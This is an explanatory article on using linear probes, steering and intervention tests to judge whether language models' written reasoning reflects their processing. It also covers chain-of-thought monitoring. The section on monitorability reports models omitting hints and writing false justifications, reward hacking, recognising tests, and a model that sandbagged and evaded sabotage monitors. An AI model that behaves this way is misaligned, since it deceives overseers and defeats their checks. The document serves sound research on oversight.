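# Using internal probes to judge whether a language model is genuinely reasoning

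## What do internal probes measure, and what could "genuinely reasoning" mean?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. An internal probe is a much smaller classifier that uses numbers computed inside the network to predict a label, such as the grammatical category of a word or the answer the model is about to give. Many recent models write long passages of working before they answer, and researchers use probes to check whether that working matches the processing behind it. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the probe works and on which of several meanings they give to "reasoning".

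### From text to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or activation. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

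Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that both add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The hidden state at layer 20 is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It matters for probing because information can stay in the sum long after the last component that used it.

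The model uses the output of its final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a function applied repeatedly, which takes only the current text as input and returns that text with one new token added. Models do cache intermediate results for speed, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens. The paper compares the model to a person working on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds and they can add only one word before each reset, so they have to write on the board anything they want to carry forward.

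### Why models write out steps

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a kind of search in which each intermediate result determines both what to do next and whether to stop. A single run through a model's layers has a fixed depth, so it cannot carry out such a search for an unlimited number of steps. The model can get past this limit by writing intermediate results in its chain of thought, the text between question and answer, so that each run can start where the last one ended. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) that may write t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

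People first got models to write chains of thought by prompting them with instructions such as "let's think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write a separate block of reasoning before the visible response. Users can switch this mode off in Qwen3.

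A language model can work through several steps without writing them down. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) distinguishes explicit reasoning, where the intermediate steps appear as text, from implicit reasoning, where they exist only as internal states and the model outputs just the answer. The length of an answer therefore doesn't show whether the model did a little computation or a lot.

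### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states, which means that training changes the probe and leaves the model alone. For a hidden state h it computes

predicted class = argmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list with one constant per class. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives one score per class, and "argmax" picks the class with the highest score.

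Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 5,120, and that a probe should predict whether a model will answer "yes" or "no" to a question. Let training have produced the weights (2, −1) for "yes" and (−1, 1) for "no", with constants 0 and 0.5. All these numbers are invented. For the hidden state (1.5, 0.5):

- the "yes" score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 2.5
- the "no" score is −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5

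The probe predicts "yes". For the hidden state (0.5, 1) the scores are 0 and 1, so it predicts "no". The softmax function, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives about 95% for "yes" in the first case and about 73% for "no" in the second. On a graph, the two classes lie on either side of a straight line, and training moves that line to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. With 5,120 numbers the arithmetic is the same, but the boundary is a flat surface in 5,120 dimensions instead of a line.

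High dimension is also why a probe should be tested on examples it has not seen. Sahoo and colleagues used 750 tasks, and a flat boundary can perfectly separate 750 points in 5,120 dimensions under any labels, even random ones, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Sahoo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the examples into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and tested them on 528 other MMLU questions and on a harder science benchmark.

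Even a good score on unseen examples can reflect the probe more than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the main criticisms of the method, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang called a control task. They gave words random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising the words, and subtracted the accuracy on this task from the accuracy on the real one. They called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more flexible, non-linear probes low selectivity, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. The check suits properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. Applying it to a chain of thought, which is much longer, is probably also difficult.

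### Related instruments

An attention probe can use information spread across several tokens. It learns how much weight to give each token position, takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and classifies the result. Boppana and colleagues chose this design because a single token deep inside a long chain of thought is unlikely to encode the model's eventual answer reliably.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers usually name it after training by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

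Unlike probes and autoencoders, steering changes the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength, to hidden states during generation and observes what the model does. The vector is often the average hidden state for one behaviour minus the average for another. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests.

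Internal geometry is the arrangement of hidden states as points in space, including whether they form clusters, how far apart the clusters are, and what paths the points trace as the text grows. One common measure is intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate one point among the others. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet.

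### Three meanings of "genuinely reasoning"

On one reading, a model genuinely reasons when its answer causally depends on the steps it has written. Researchers can test this by deleting, shortening or altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

Causal dependence is a weaker condition than faithfulness, which requires written reasoning to reflect the process that produced the answer. Levy and colleagues show the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term comes from a formula applied to all the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth term writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs every earlier number to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain the calculation because it doesn't contain the formula. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work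 just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about each of them. Levy and colleagues conclude that an answer can depend on written steps that don't explain it. The example proves only that this is possible, and how often models do something similar is an empirical question.

**An open answer.** On another reading, a model genuinely reasons if its answer is still open while it writes the steps. If the answer is already settled internally before the text gives it, this is called early commitment, and text that continues to read as deliberation is performative reasoning. Boppana and colleagues likewise call reasoning "genuine" when the model's internal confidence grows in step with the conclusions visible in the text, and "performative" when that confidence comes well before the text shows it.

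A model's answer can be more or less settled when it starts reasoning. If a probe gives one option 70% at the first line, that indicates the model leans toward that option, and a researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was still open must choose a threshold. Even high early confidence does not prove that later steps could not have changed the answer.

**Inference instead of recall.** The third reading concerns how the model reached its answer, regardless of the text it wrote. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two simpler ways to get a correct answer. Memorisation reproduces a token sequence seen in training and fails when the wording changes much. Comprehension, as they use the term, relies on learned associations. For example, when asked where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because it associates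 that phrase with "people".

Changing a problem so that inference and recall give different answers can tell them apart. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests this by changing the numbers in problems. A model that recalled a stored solution would still give the original answer. The models typically did so in around 30% of cases when they answered without a new reasoning trace. When they could write one, the share often fell below 25% for smaller models and, in most languages, below 20% for the 32-billion-parameter model. When the experimenters paraphrased the problems instead, again without a new trace, at least one of ten attempts was correct more than 70% of the time. The same model apparently recalls some answers and works out others, so "does this model reason?" is too coarse a question when reasoning means inference rather than recall.

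Some researchers reject the word "reasoning" for language models. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the field now uses it to describe the format of the output, not a logical process. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function from the current context to a probability for each next token, and argues that training gives it statistical regularities but doesn't guarantee logical consistency. The Markov description alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it fits any machine with finite memory whose next state depends on its present one, including a program that checks proofs. Højer's proposed measurements are more useful. One is how much the model's predictions shift when the input is reworded but its logic stays the same, which is close to what the paraphrase test measures. Researchers can run this experiment whether or not they would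 call the result reasoning.

An easy question shows how the three meanings differ. Nwadike and colleagues quote an MMLU question on what to call the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The options are appeal to ignorance, double negative, equivocation and burden of proof. Imagine that a reasoning model writes a page in which it defines each option, expresses doubt twice and correctly picks "appeal to ignorance".

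- *Inference:* it fails, most likely. The question tests recall of a term, and a person who had never met the term could not derive it from the question.
- *Open answer:* it fails if a probe can already predict the choice with near certainty at the first line.
- *Causal dependence:* suppose that a researcher rewrites the end of the page so that it endorses "equivocation", and the model then answers "equivocation". The answer depends on the text, and the model passes.

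If the researcher had deleted the page instead, the model might well have given the right answer anyway. Text can change an answer without being necessary for it, so even a test of causal dependence can give different results depending on the intervention. A model can also infer an answer without using the steps it writes. If it adds two small numbers within its layers and then writes out the carrying of digits, it has inferred the sum, but the written steps came too late to contribute.

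Probes are most directly useful for testing whether the model's answer is still undecided, because a researcher can apply them at every point in the text. To test whether the answer causally depends on the text, the researcher has to change the text. Testing whether the model inferred the answer or recalled it requires problems on which recall would give the wrong answer.

### Why a decodable label is not yet evidence of a process

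A model can write the same solution in three lines or forty, as a numbered list or as a monologue full of "wait" and "let me check". Output style, meaning wording, length and layout, can vary like this while the underlying inference stays the same. Thinking mode changes all three, so a probe that separates hidden states with thinking on from hidden states with thinking off may have detected only a difference in style. For this reason, Sahoo and colleagues turned thinking off and took hidden states at the last token of the input, before the model generated any output. This excludes the style of the output, but the format of the question can still reveal the label.

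A label is decodable if a probe can predict it from a model's hidden states. The model may still not use that information, and Belinkov considers this gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing.

A probe can succeed because its label is correlated with something else that the hidden states encode. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the hidden states encode which word is present. Most words usually belong to one category, so word identity is enough for a high score. A probe can also succeed by computing the label instead of reading it from the hidden states. If a hidden state contains two numbers, a flexible enough probe could learn to add them, and its success would not show that the model had computed the sum. Using a linear probe reduces this risk.

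A model can also encode information without using it in its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials on which a model chose the wrong one of roughly fifty candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes easily read the count from certain final-layer hidden states that no longer affected the prediction. Replacing certain middle-layer hidden states flipped the prediction even though probes found little count information in them, so a failed probe doesn't show that a hidden state is irrelevant.

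Researchers intervene on the model to learn whether it uses what a probe finds. In amnesic probing, they remove the component of each hidden state along the probe's direction, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. In the two-number example, that direction is the "yes" weights minus the "no" weights, (3, −2). Removing it turns (1.5, 0.5) into roughly (0.69, 1.04). After removal, every hidden state gets a "no" score exactly 0.5 above its "yes" score, so the probe can no longer tell the cases apart. If the model's answers get worse, the removed component mattered, provided that the removal did not damage other information. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues did this with grammatical properties, high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large drop in the model's performance. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out,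 the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Another difficulty is that nobody can label which hidden states are reasoning, the way linguists can label the grammatical category of each word in a text. Researchers have to train probes on a stand-in. Sahoo and colleagues used the benchmark a question came from, and Boppana and colleagues used the answer the model eventually gave. A probe learns to predict the stand-in, and its accuracy doesn't show how well the stand-in represents reasoning.

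## Why check a model's internals instead of trusting its written reasoning?

Many overseers of AI systems already read what a model writes before it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes, describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Developers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look at it more closely. The case for examining hidden states as well runs as follows:

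1. Overseers want to catch bad intent and faulty logic before they cause harm, and a chain of thought can contain signs of both.
2. Reading it works only as far as the text reflects the processing behind the answer or action.
3. In experiments, models have left out things that changed their answers, and have written steps on which their answers barely depended.
4. Overseers therefore need evidence that does not rest on taking the text at face value, and hidden states may supply it.

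This argument is stronger if the written reasoning often omits something important, and if it does so in dangerous situations as well as on exam questions.

### What overseers can find in the text

A chain of thought often contains more than the answer does because developers usually reward only the final answer when they train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Korbak and colleagues explain that the steps can therefore contain things that training has discouraged in the answers, including an intent to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their reward or manipulated data have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

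Written reasoning can also show that a test is unreliable because the model has recognised it as a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled episodes of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

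### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Two of their methods, described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), were arranging the worked examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern and attributing an answer to an authority. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, these cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. The models wrote step by step because they were prompted to, so the result left open whether models trained to reason would mention such cues more often.

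In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that influence their answers. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. When a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

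In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but, according to Young, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exame reports that they also often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer. A false justification is worse for an overseer than an omission because it gives them an argument for the wrong conclusion.

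Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

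DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three likely reasons: more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. Young's other method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
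|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Suppose a model writes "the professor favours B, but I will work it out myself" and then argues for B. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the argument relies on the professor may not. The acknowledgement percentages therefore depend on the definition used as well as on the model. They can also be too low, because a small change to a prompt can tip an uncertain model toward another option by chance, and then there is no influence to report.

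Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test. According to Exame, they showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument and that argument produces the answer, a reader can still find the error but not its source. The hint experiments establish that models omit influences, but they are weaker evidence that the written steps played no part in the answer.

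### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers test whether the written steps affect a model's answer by changing them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant and eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each chain off at every point, from before the first sentence to after the last, and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of a four-sentence chain as after all four, the last three sentences did not change the answer.

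The results varied widely by task. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The chain of thought also improved accuracy most on AQuA, from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science set the model scored 96% with or without it. On LogiQA, however, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain of thought often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

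Lanham and colleagues also replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had correctly calculated 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, it calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the original figure, so in this case the model followed the altered reasoning over the question. Across tasks, the results broadly matched those from cutting the text.

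Larger models' answers can depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought less often than a 13-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the experimenters could control difficulty, answers depended less on the written reasoning for larger models and easier sums. This is probably because models rely on written steps for problems they cannot solve without them, and more capable models have fewer such problems.

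If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is cut, that doesn't prove the reasoning was misleading. A model might know that ice floats, write a correct explanation of why and give the same answer without it. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the decision can still be faithful. They say a key limitation of their work is that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could not compare the text with it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out a design to address this gap. The design is to corrupt a reasoning step, remove everything after it and examine the model's internal states as well as its answer.

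### Text as state instead of a report

Levy and colleagues treat reasoning tokens as state, the information one run of the model leaves so that the next can continue, rather than as a log of what the model has done. Many different computations can leave the same state, so a reader cannot be certain which one produced it.

One of the two mistakes they say readers make is to assume that the text is complete. In the same example, a program could compute two terms in each run but write down only the second, recomputing the missing terms whenever it needed them. It would write 1, 5 and 42. Each number would be correct and useful, but half the intermediate results would be missing.

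It is also a mistake to assume that the words mean the same to the model as to the reader. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code for something unrelated to reconsidering, but they do not show that this happens. An experiment by Lanham and colleagues is some evidence against it. They had another model reword the start of each chain of thought, and accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks. If the useful information had been in the choice of words, accuracy should have fallen. A code in the content could survive rewording, though. For example, if a program added 10 to each number in its notes, a paraphrase would keep the altered numbers and the code would still work. The experiment also predates reasoning models, whose chains of thought are far longer than four sentences.

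Levy and colleagues claim that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of a model's reasoning, but the experiments they cite support only the weaker claim that the tokens are often unfaithful. They also acknowledge that training on huge amounts of human writing may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense, which would make the text a reasonable guide. Their more lasting point is that improving faithfulness would require the same tokens to carry what the model's next run needs and also describe what earlier runs did, and a compact working note may be a poor description.

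### When the text is a good guide

Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete but still defend reading them. They distinguish between a model tending to write out its reasoning and needing to. On an easy question, a model may tend to write out its reasoning but may not always do so. On a hard enough task, it must, because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, and any series of dependent steps too long for one pass has to go through the text.

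The hint experiments test only whether a model habitually reports using a hint, because it can copy the answer without any working-out. A model that fails to mention a professor's opinion 46% of the time might still be unable to plan a theft of its own weights without writing the plan down. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the most severe harms would require planning of this kind, but they call it an open question. They also note that a chain of thought on a hard task could contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part happens internally. For example, a model may need only one short step to decide to sabotage a program, even if it needs thousands to write it.

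A monitor can also be useful when the text is not fully faithful, but the text must differ often enough between cases of misbehaviour and ordinary ones. Researchers call the relevant property monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute defines it as how well overseers can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents it as a concrete alternative to faithfulness and proposes measuring two aspects, legibility and coverage. Legibility is roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

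OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and leaves 80% of innocent cases alone scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it leaves no innocent cases alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that reading chains of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Researchers can measure this without settling whether the text accurately describes the model's computation, but the score applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the test.

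### What changed in 2026

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that the usefulness of written reasoning could be fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English. Developers might grade the steps for length, style or acceptable content, which would reward text that looks right. Even if they graded only the answers, this could also change the steps, because the same network writes both. New architectures might let models carry out long reasoning without words.

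Some of these conditions have since arisen. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI was fairly optimistic about chain-of-thought monitoring in spring 2026. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this limited control as a safeguard, because it makes it harder for a model to clean up its reasoning text for a monitor. In April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described chain-of-thought monitorability as an important part of the company's safety strategy.

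The September release of GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower" monitorability at most output lengths.

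OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports decreases on its standard monitorability evaluations. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument from necessity. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean better behaviour, less revealing text or both.

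Astra's design adds to the concern because it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each written token. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that their main fear was that other companies might follow this precedent and extend the technique until no human could understand a model's reasoning steps.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor: how well it reasons without writing anything, and how well it can control what it writes. Better prediction of ordinary text in the first stage of training improved unwritten reasoning, as did some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect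 but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. It also reports that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but that the extra text takes more computing power and time, which creates economic pressure against this option.

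Evidence from outside OpenAI supports its expectation. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. In the institute's accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than the team had expected.

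Giving a monitor a model's full chain of thought can make it worse at catching violations. Exame reports that in a simulation by the institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the decline, so the result may not generalise. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled the monitor. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

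### What a reading of the internals could add

By September OpenAI was calling for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's November study also recommends that overseers analyse actions, results and internal processes. Probes are one such technique, and could provide the comparison that Lanham and colleagues lacked by estimating the model's answer while its written reasoning still leaves the question open. Boppana and colleagues found that, on easy questions, probes could often predict the answer long before a text monitor could.

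However, a probe is not entirely independent of the text. Hidden states late in a chain of thought encode the words written so far, so a probe may predict the answer from a conclusion that any reader could see. Researchers therefore have to compare the probe's predictions with those of a reader given the same portion of the text. The safety argument also concerns deception. A probe trained to predict whether a model will choose A, B, C or D can indicate when the choice was settled, but not whether the model intends to deceive anyone. Detecting deceptive intent would take a different probe, trained on examples where researchers already know the intent.

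## Is the answer already fixed before the reasoning is written?

Researchers look for a model's answer at the last token before the chain of thought, the earliest point where a probe could find it. They have the model answer several hundred questions with written reasoning. For each question, they record the model's final answer and its hidden state at that token, and they train a probe to predict the answer from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the hidden states held information about the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

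### Predicting the answer from the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) ran this experiment on five small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B). These models are not reasoning models. They wrote out steps because the prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe used the hidden state at that final colon.

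Every question had two possible answers, and there were four tasks:

- *Anachronisms:* does a sentence contain one, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone?
- *Social judgement:* is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- *Sports:* is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
- *Logic:* given a short description of, say, the order of three books on a shelf, is a statement about them right?

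Cox and colleagues used 500 questions per task for training and 500 for testing. They shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe had to predict "yes" or "no" and not a letter. They built the probe by averaging the hidden states for "yes" and for "no" and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a direction w, and the score for a new hidden state h is the cosine of the angle between the two:

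score = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

A high score predicts "yes". The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three "yes" cases score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and two "no" cases score 0.6 and 0.1. The "yes" case scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

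Cox and colleagues found an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In the table below, the ranges span the five models, and the accuracy gains are averages over them. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per combination, in which the experimenters replaced the chain of thought with either an ellipsis or a version that implied the opposite answer.

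| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from written reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgement | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

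The AUC figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test questions. Cox and colleagues point out that the probes did worst on logic, where written reasoning helped the models most, and conclude that the models work out those answers as they write. The pattern across tasks fits this conclusion, but it reverses when the models are compared on the logic task alone. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from written reasoning, 24 points, and its probe also had the highest AUC. One possible reason is that a more accurate model answers more consistently, which makes its answers easier to predict from the question.

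### A predictable answer may not be a decision

A question can make one answer likely before the model has chosen one. For example, the word "iPhone" in a sentence about the Second World War strongly suggests an anachronism. A probe that only detected a mention of recent technology next to an old event would score well without detecting a decision by the model. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the question would show how much of the probe's success comes from such cues in the wording.

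A probe at the last prompt token can only predict which answer the model tends to give to a question. The hidden state there depends only on the prompt, so it is identical each time the model answers the same question. Cox and colleagues sampled the models' text with some randomness, so a model could answer "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, and no probe at that position could tell the two runs apart.

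An AUC near 1 therefore shows that randomness in sampling the text hardly ever changed the answer. Reliable calculation in the text would have the same effect. A pupil who never makes mistakes in long division will always reach the answer determined by the question, but still needs to do the working. A linear probe could not do the division itself, so its success on such problems would be stronger evidence that the model had already computed the answer than its success on questions where a single word hints at the answer.

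*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model states its answer, whether that answer will be right. The apparent benefit of using hidden states was about three times as large when the comparison left out the difficulty of the question. Difficulty did not explain all of the signal, because on a logic task some of it remained between different runs on the same question. For one of the models, the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty, and the first tokens of the reasoning predicted more.

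The two interventions in the table are better evidence on whether the answer was settled. In 18 of the 20 combinations, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers, which Cox and colleagues take as support for the view that the model commits to its answer early. A probe score cannot replace this test. In one exception, Gemma 2 9B on sports, the probe's AUC was 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of answers.

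Inserting wrong reasoning had its largest effect on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect and written reasoning was least necessary. It made every model change more than half of its correct answers on that task. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary text can still overturn them. On this evidence, the answer is often available before the reasoning is written, but it is not fixed.

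### What steering adds

Steering can test whether the probe's direction affects the answer or is only correlated with it. Cox and colleagues steered with αw, where a positive strength α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". They took questions that a model had answered correctly, pushed toward the wrong answer and increased the strength in steps of 2, up to 20. Any large enough disturbance could change a model's answer, so they also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

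Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than steering along random directions for every model and task, and the gap was widest for the two largest models. Random directions also flipped many answers, at a rate that tended to level off around 50%, as expected from guessing between two options. Strong steering also produced more responses with no readable answer, which cut most of the trials short. According to a later study by Jo, an earlier version of the paper claimed flips in over half of cases. The current version claims only that flip rates are often well above those for random directions.

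Cox and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini classify the written reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers. They were most interested in two patterns. In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the new answer, as when a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the model states correct facts but draws a conclusion that does not follow from them. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

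Most responses combined both patterns. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, 108 contained false statements and a conclusion that did not follow from them, while 47 showed only confabulation and 40 only non-entailment. The judge labeled the remaining five sound, which must be a mistake because their answers were wrong. When the same judge classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

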